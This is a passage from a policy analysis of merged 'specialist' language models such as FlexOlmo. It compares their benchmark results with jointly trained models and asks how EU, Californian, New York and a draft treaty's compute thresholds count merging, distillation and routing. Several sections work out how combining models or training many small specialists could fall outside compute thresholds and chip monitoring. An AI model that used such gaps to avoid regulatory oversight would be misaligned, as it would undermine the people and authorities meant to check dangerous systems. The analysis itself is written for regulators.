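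Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison for FlexOlmo, because their joint model was also a mixture of experts. They trained it from the same base as FlexOlmo's specialists, using either the same amount of compute as the specialists or twice as much. Joint training used about twice as much compute per token, so at equal compute the joint model could train on only half the data.

| Test | FlexOlmo | Joint model, equal compute | Joint model, double compute |
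|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 59.9 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| Mathematics | 50.7 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 47.1 | 48.6 | 54.4 |
| Code | 17.3 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| Average of eight categories | 47.8 | 46.3 | 51.5 |

At equal compute, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than the joint model on average but clearly lower on code. At double the compute, the joint model won in all eight categories. These results are consistent with those of Morrison and colleagues, whose newer mixture came within 1.4 points of full joint retraining. Separate training seems to lower average performance little or not at all, so the parents' summed compute gives a reasonable first estimate of a well-built mixture's overall performance.

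It is a worse guess for any particular skill. Shi and colleagues also built a full version of FlexOlmo with a public expert and seven specialists, and compared it with each of those models alone.

| Test | Best single model | Full FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Entrance exams (AGIEval) | 42.0 | 45.1 |
| Writing news | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Mathematics | 53.1 | 48.5 |
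| Code | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing poetry | 67.5 | 62.2 |

The combined model beat all of its parents on exams covering several subjects, but did worse than the relevant specialist in mathematics, code and poetry. Pooling the compute of eight models mostly widened the range of subjects the model could handle. If the danger lies in very high capability in one subject, the strongest parent's compute is a better guide to it than the total.

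Shi and colleagues built another version of FlexOlmo from a stronger base and compared it with OLMo 2, which had been trained further from the same base with the same training budget. FlexOlmo averaged 52.8 and OLMo 2 averaged 49.8, but FlexOlmo used 2.5 times as much compute to produce its answers. Training compute thresholds don't count that extra compute.

### How much of the training was really separate

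In all these experiments, the specialists shared a base model whose training had already used much of the total compute. Branch-Train-MiX started from Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens. Training the three specialists took another 453 billion tokens combined, and the final joint stage took 80 billion.

| Experiment | Share of all training that went into the common base |
|---|---|
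| Branch-Train-Merge, eight specialists | 50% of compute |
| FlexOlmo, eight parts | About 71% of tokens |
| Branch-Train-MiX | About 79% of tokens |
| FlexOlmo on the stronger base | Over 96% of tokens |

The experiments mainly show that developers can split the last part of training without losing much performance. Only Branch-Train-Merge split as much as half of training, and it is the oldest of the studies and measured text prediction instead of skills. Nobody in these studies turned many small models with little shared training into the equivalent of one large model.

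The experiments also used far less training compute than the models that regulators worry about. By the rule of thumb, the larger FlexOlmo test took roughly 1.7 × 10²³ operations in total, about a sixtieth of the European Union's main threshold.

### A merge measured against the EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider (the company or person that puts it on the market) must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyber attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the compute.

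Under paragraph 121, if someone creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the total should include the compute used to train those weights. The paragraph also covers models that incorporate existing weights in other ways, so it should apply to an assembled mixture of experts.

Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and four developers each spend another 1.5 × 10²⁴ on a specialist. Each specialist then has a total of 7.5 × 10²⁴, three quarters of the threshold. Merging all four gives

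6 × 10²⁴ + 4 × (1.5 × 10²⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

which is 20% over the threshold. This calculation counts the base once. Paragraph 121 doesn't specify whether to do so, and the answer sometimes matters:

| Specialists merged | Total, counting the base once | Total, counting the base for every specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.90 × 10²⁵ | 1.50 × 10²⁵ |
| Three | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 2.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Four | 1.20 × 10²⁵ | 3.00 × 10²⁵ |

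Counting the base model's compute once fits better with the Commission's general rule of including all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The base's developer performed those operations only once, however many specialists came from them. The two readings give different answers only for the merge of two specialists.

Totals this close to the threshold are also hard to measure precisely. The Commission lets providers choose their own estimation method, including the six-operations rule, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. An honest estimate for the four-way merge could be as low as 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

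Adding up the parents' compute changes the legal result only when the base's compute is already fairly close to the threshold. If each of four specialists adds a quarter of the base's compute, as in the example, each specialist totals 1.25 times the base's compute and the merge totals twice as much as the base. The specialists fall below 10²⁵ operations and the merge above it only if the base took between 5 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁴. If the base took less, the merge also stays under the threshold, and if it took more, every specialist is already over it.

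Some downloadable models are near this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Merging four such specialists would bring the total to about 8 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and roughly to the threshold for gpt-oss-120B.

### Who has to act on the total

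It may be unclear who is responsible for a merged model that exceeds the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the aim as placing duties only on those who make significant changes.

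In the example, a third of the base model's compute is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each specialist's developer used only 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so none of them becomes a provider. The person who merges the specialists uses almost no compute. If only that compute counts as the modification, the one-third test doesn't make them a provider either, even though the merged model is over the threshold for systemic risk.

The result is different if the modification includes the training behind the other parents. If the original model is one specialist with a total of 7.5 × 10²⁴, the other three add 4.5 × 10²⁴, well over the one-third threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁴. This reading fits the purpose of paragraph 121, but that paragraph is about the model's total and doesn't settle who the provider is.

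The duties also depend on someone putting the model on the market, as a company does when it sells access to a merged model. The person of most concern in the original example downloads three specialists, merges them and keeps the result on a private computer, so the duties don't apply.

Even a conscientious provider of a merged model may not know its total training compute, because the developers of the parent models may never have published the figures. If they did publish the number of weights and training tokens, the rule of six operations per weight per token gives a usable estimate. For example, the Commission uses it to estimate 7.5 × 10²² operations for a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

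The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute, so a dangerous merged model with total training compute of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could still fall under the stricter rules if the Commission found out about it. A provider can also contest the classification of a model that is over the threshold.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority. The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines when technology or experience makes it necessary, but its summary page listed no revision as of April 2026.

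### Distillation and models used side by side

Combining the same specialists' abilities in another way can give a different total. Under paragraph 122, a provider who trains a model by distillation doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a developer starts from the same base and trains it on answers from all four specialists, spending 5 × 10²³ operations to produce the answers and train on them. The total is 6.5 × 10²⁴, barely half of the merge's total, although the specialists contributed to both models.

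The Commission counts the operations that teacher models use to write the answers, including answers the developer discards, unless the resulting data is publicly accessible. But writing answers usually takes far less compute than training the model that writes them.

There is a reasonable case for treating merging and distillation differently. A merged model contains weights produced by training its parents, whereas a distilled model is trained only on examples of its teacher's output. Distillation is also very common, and developers often can't find out how much compute was used to train a teacher they access through an online service. However, the distinction depends on how a developer made the model rather than on what the model can do. The Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

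Paragraph 121 applies to a model made from combined weights, but a router that passes each question to one of four intact specialists combines no weights. Each specialist keeps its own training compute total of 7.5 × 10²⁴. Routing outperformed the merged model on Gilestro's hard tasks, so the higher-scoring combination can have the lower official count.

### A stricter draft agreement and two American laws

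Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much lower limits. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10²³.

The separate limit matters for specialists because they start from models that may already be powerful. Four developers could each use 9 × 10²² operations to train a specialist and stay within the limit, but a merge of the four would contain 3.6 × 10²³ operations of further training. When Scher and colleagues explain their limits, they discuss individual training runs and don't mention merging. But all four runs would be large enough to need approval, so the authorities would at least know about the specialists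 and could consider them together.

Smaller specialists would be harder to track. The draft would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the speed and 50% utilization the Commission assumes in one example, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. This limit would prevent a large secret run on one such group of chips, but not the training of many small specialists in different places. Each 10²²-operation specialist would add only about 1% of the banned amount, so a merge would need many of them to accumulate much compute, and merging many models tends to dilute their skills.

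Spreading one training run over many sites differs from merging because the sites exchange updates throughout the run and jointly train a single model. The whole run therefore counts towards the limit, however small each site is.

The American thresholds are higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. SB 53 doesn't mention merging. A merge might count as a material modification, but the wording doesn't clearly include compute that other developers used to train the other models in the merge. Many of the law's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

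The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same number of operations and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. It didn't mention merging either, but unlike the EU's rules, it expressly covered some models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law.

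| Rule | Main compute threshold | Treatment of merging | Four-specialist merge in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | 10²⁵ | Adds the compute behind the merged weights | Over |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training) | Limits apply to training runs; no mention of merging | Over, as is the base itself |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No mention | Under, however the parents are counted |
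| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 10²⁶ | No mention; covers some distilled models | Under, however the parents are counted |

### How well compute tracks danger now

In December 2026, Anthropic gave reasons to doubt that compute is still a good measure of danger. Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's 2026 models, most of which used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese). Discussing what these figures meant for regulation, co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, ability could rise even faster without larger training runs.

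McCandlish said that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

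Anthropic's change is large compared with anything that merging does in the example. The four-way merge contains 1.6 times as much compute as one of its parents, while the company wants to lower the threshold by a factor of ten. For a base model with *b* operations and *n* specialists that each add *s*, the ratio of the merge's total to one parent's is

(*b* + *ns*) / (*b* + *s*)

With *b* at 6 × 10²⁴ and *s* at 1.5 × 10²⁴, reaching a ratio of ten would take 46 specialists. It is therefore much easier to get more capability from a given amount of compute by improving algorithms than by merging. Better algorithms also strengthen the specialists, so even if a merge is harmless today, a later one with the same official compute total may be more dangerous.

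The disclosure also affects international agreements. Scher and colleagues recognized that models trained at their limit would become more capable over time, so they included restrictions on research into algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's figures were bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller unmonitored groups might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even 10²⁶ is a hundred times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, so the figures don't show that anyone can train a frontier model below it.

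Another possible measure is a base model's loss before further training. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers set themselves limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after improving their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior to an agreed level. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as extra compute, so a loss limit would catch an efficient base model that a compute threshold misses. But specialists made from the same base model all have the same loss on this measure, whether or not their later training makes them dangerous.

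Compute has a similar weakness, because a specialist can gain a lot of skill from little training. FlexOlmo's mathematics specialist trained on 50 billion tokens, 5% as many as its base, and its score rose from 8.2 to 53.1. The code specialist's score rose from 1.1 to 21.0 with the same amount of training. A regulator who tracked only large base models would count most of the compute behind a merged model but miss the training that gave it these skills. Compute can help a regulator decide which base models to watch, but the regulator would need to test the capabilities of each specialist made from them to find the dangerous ones.
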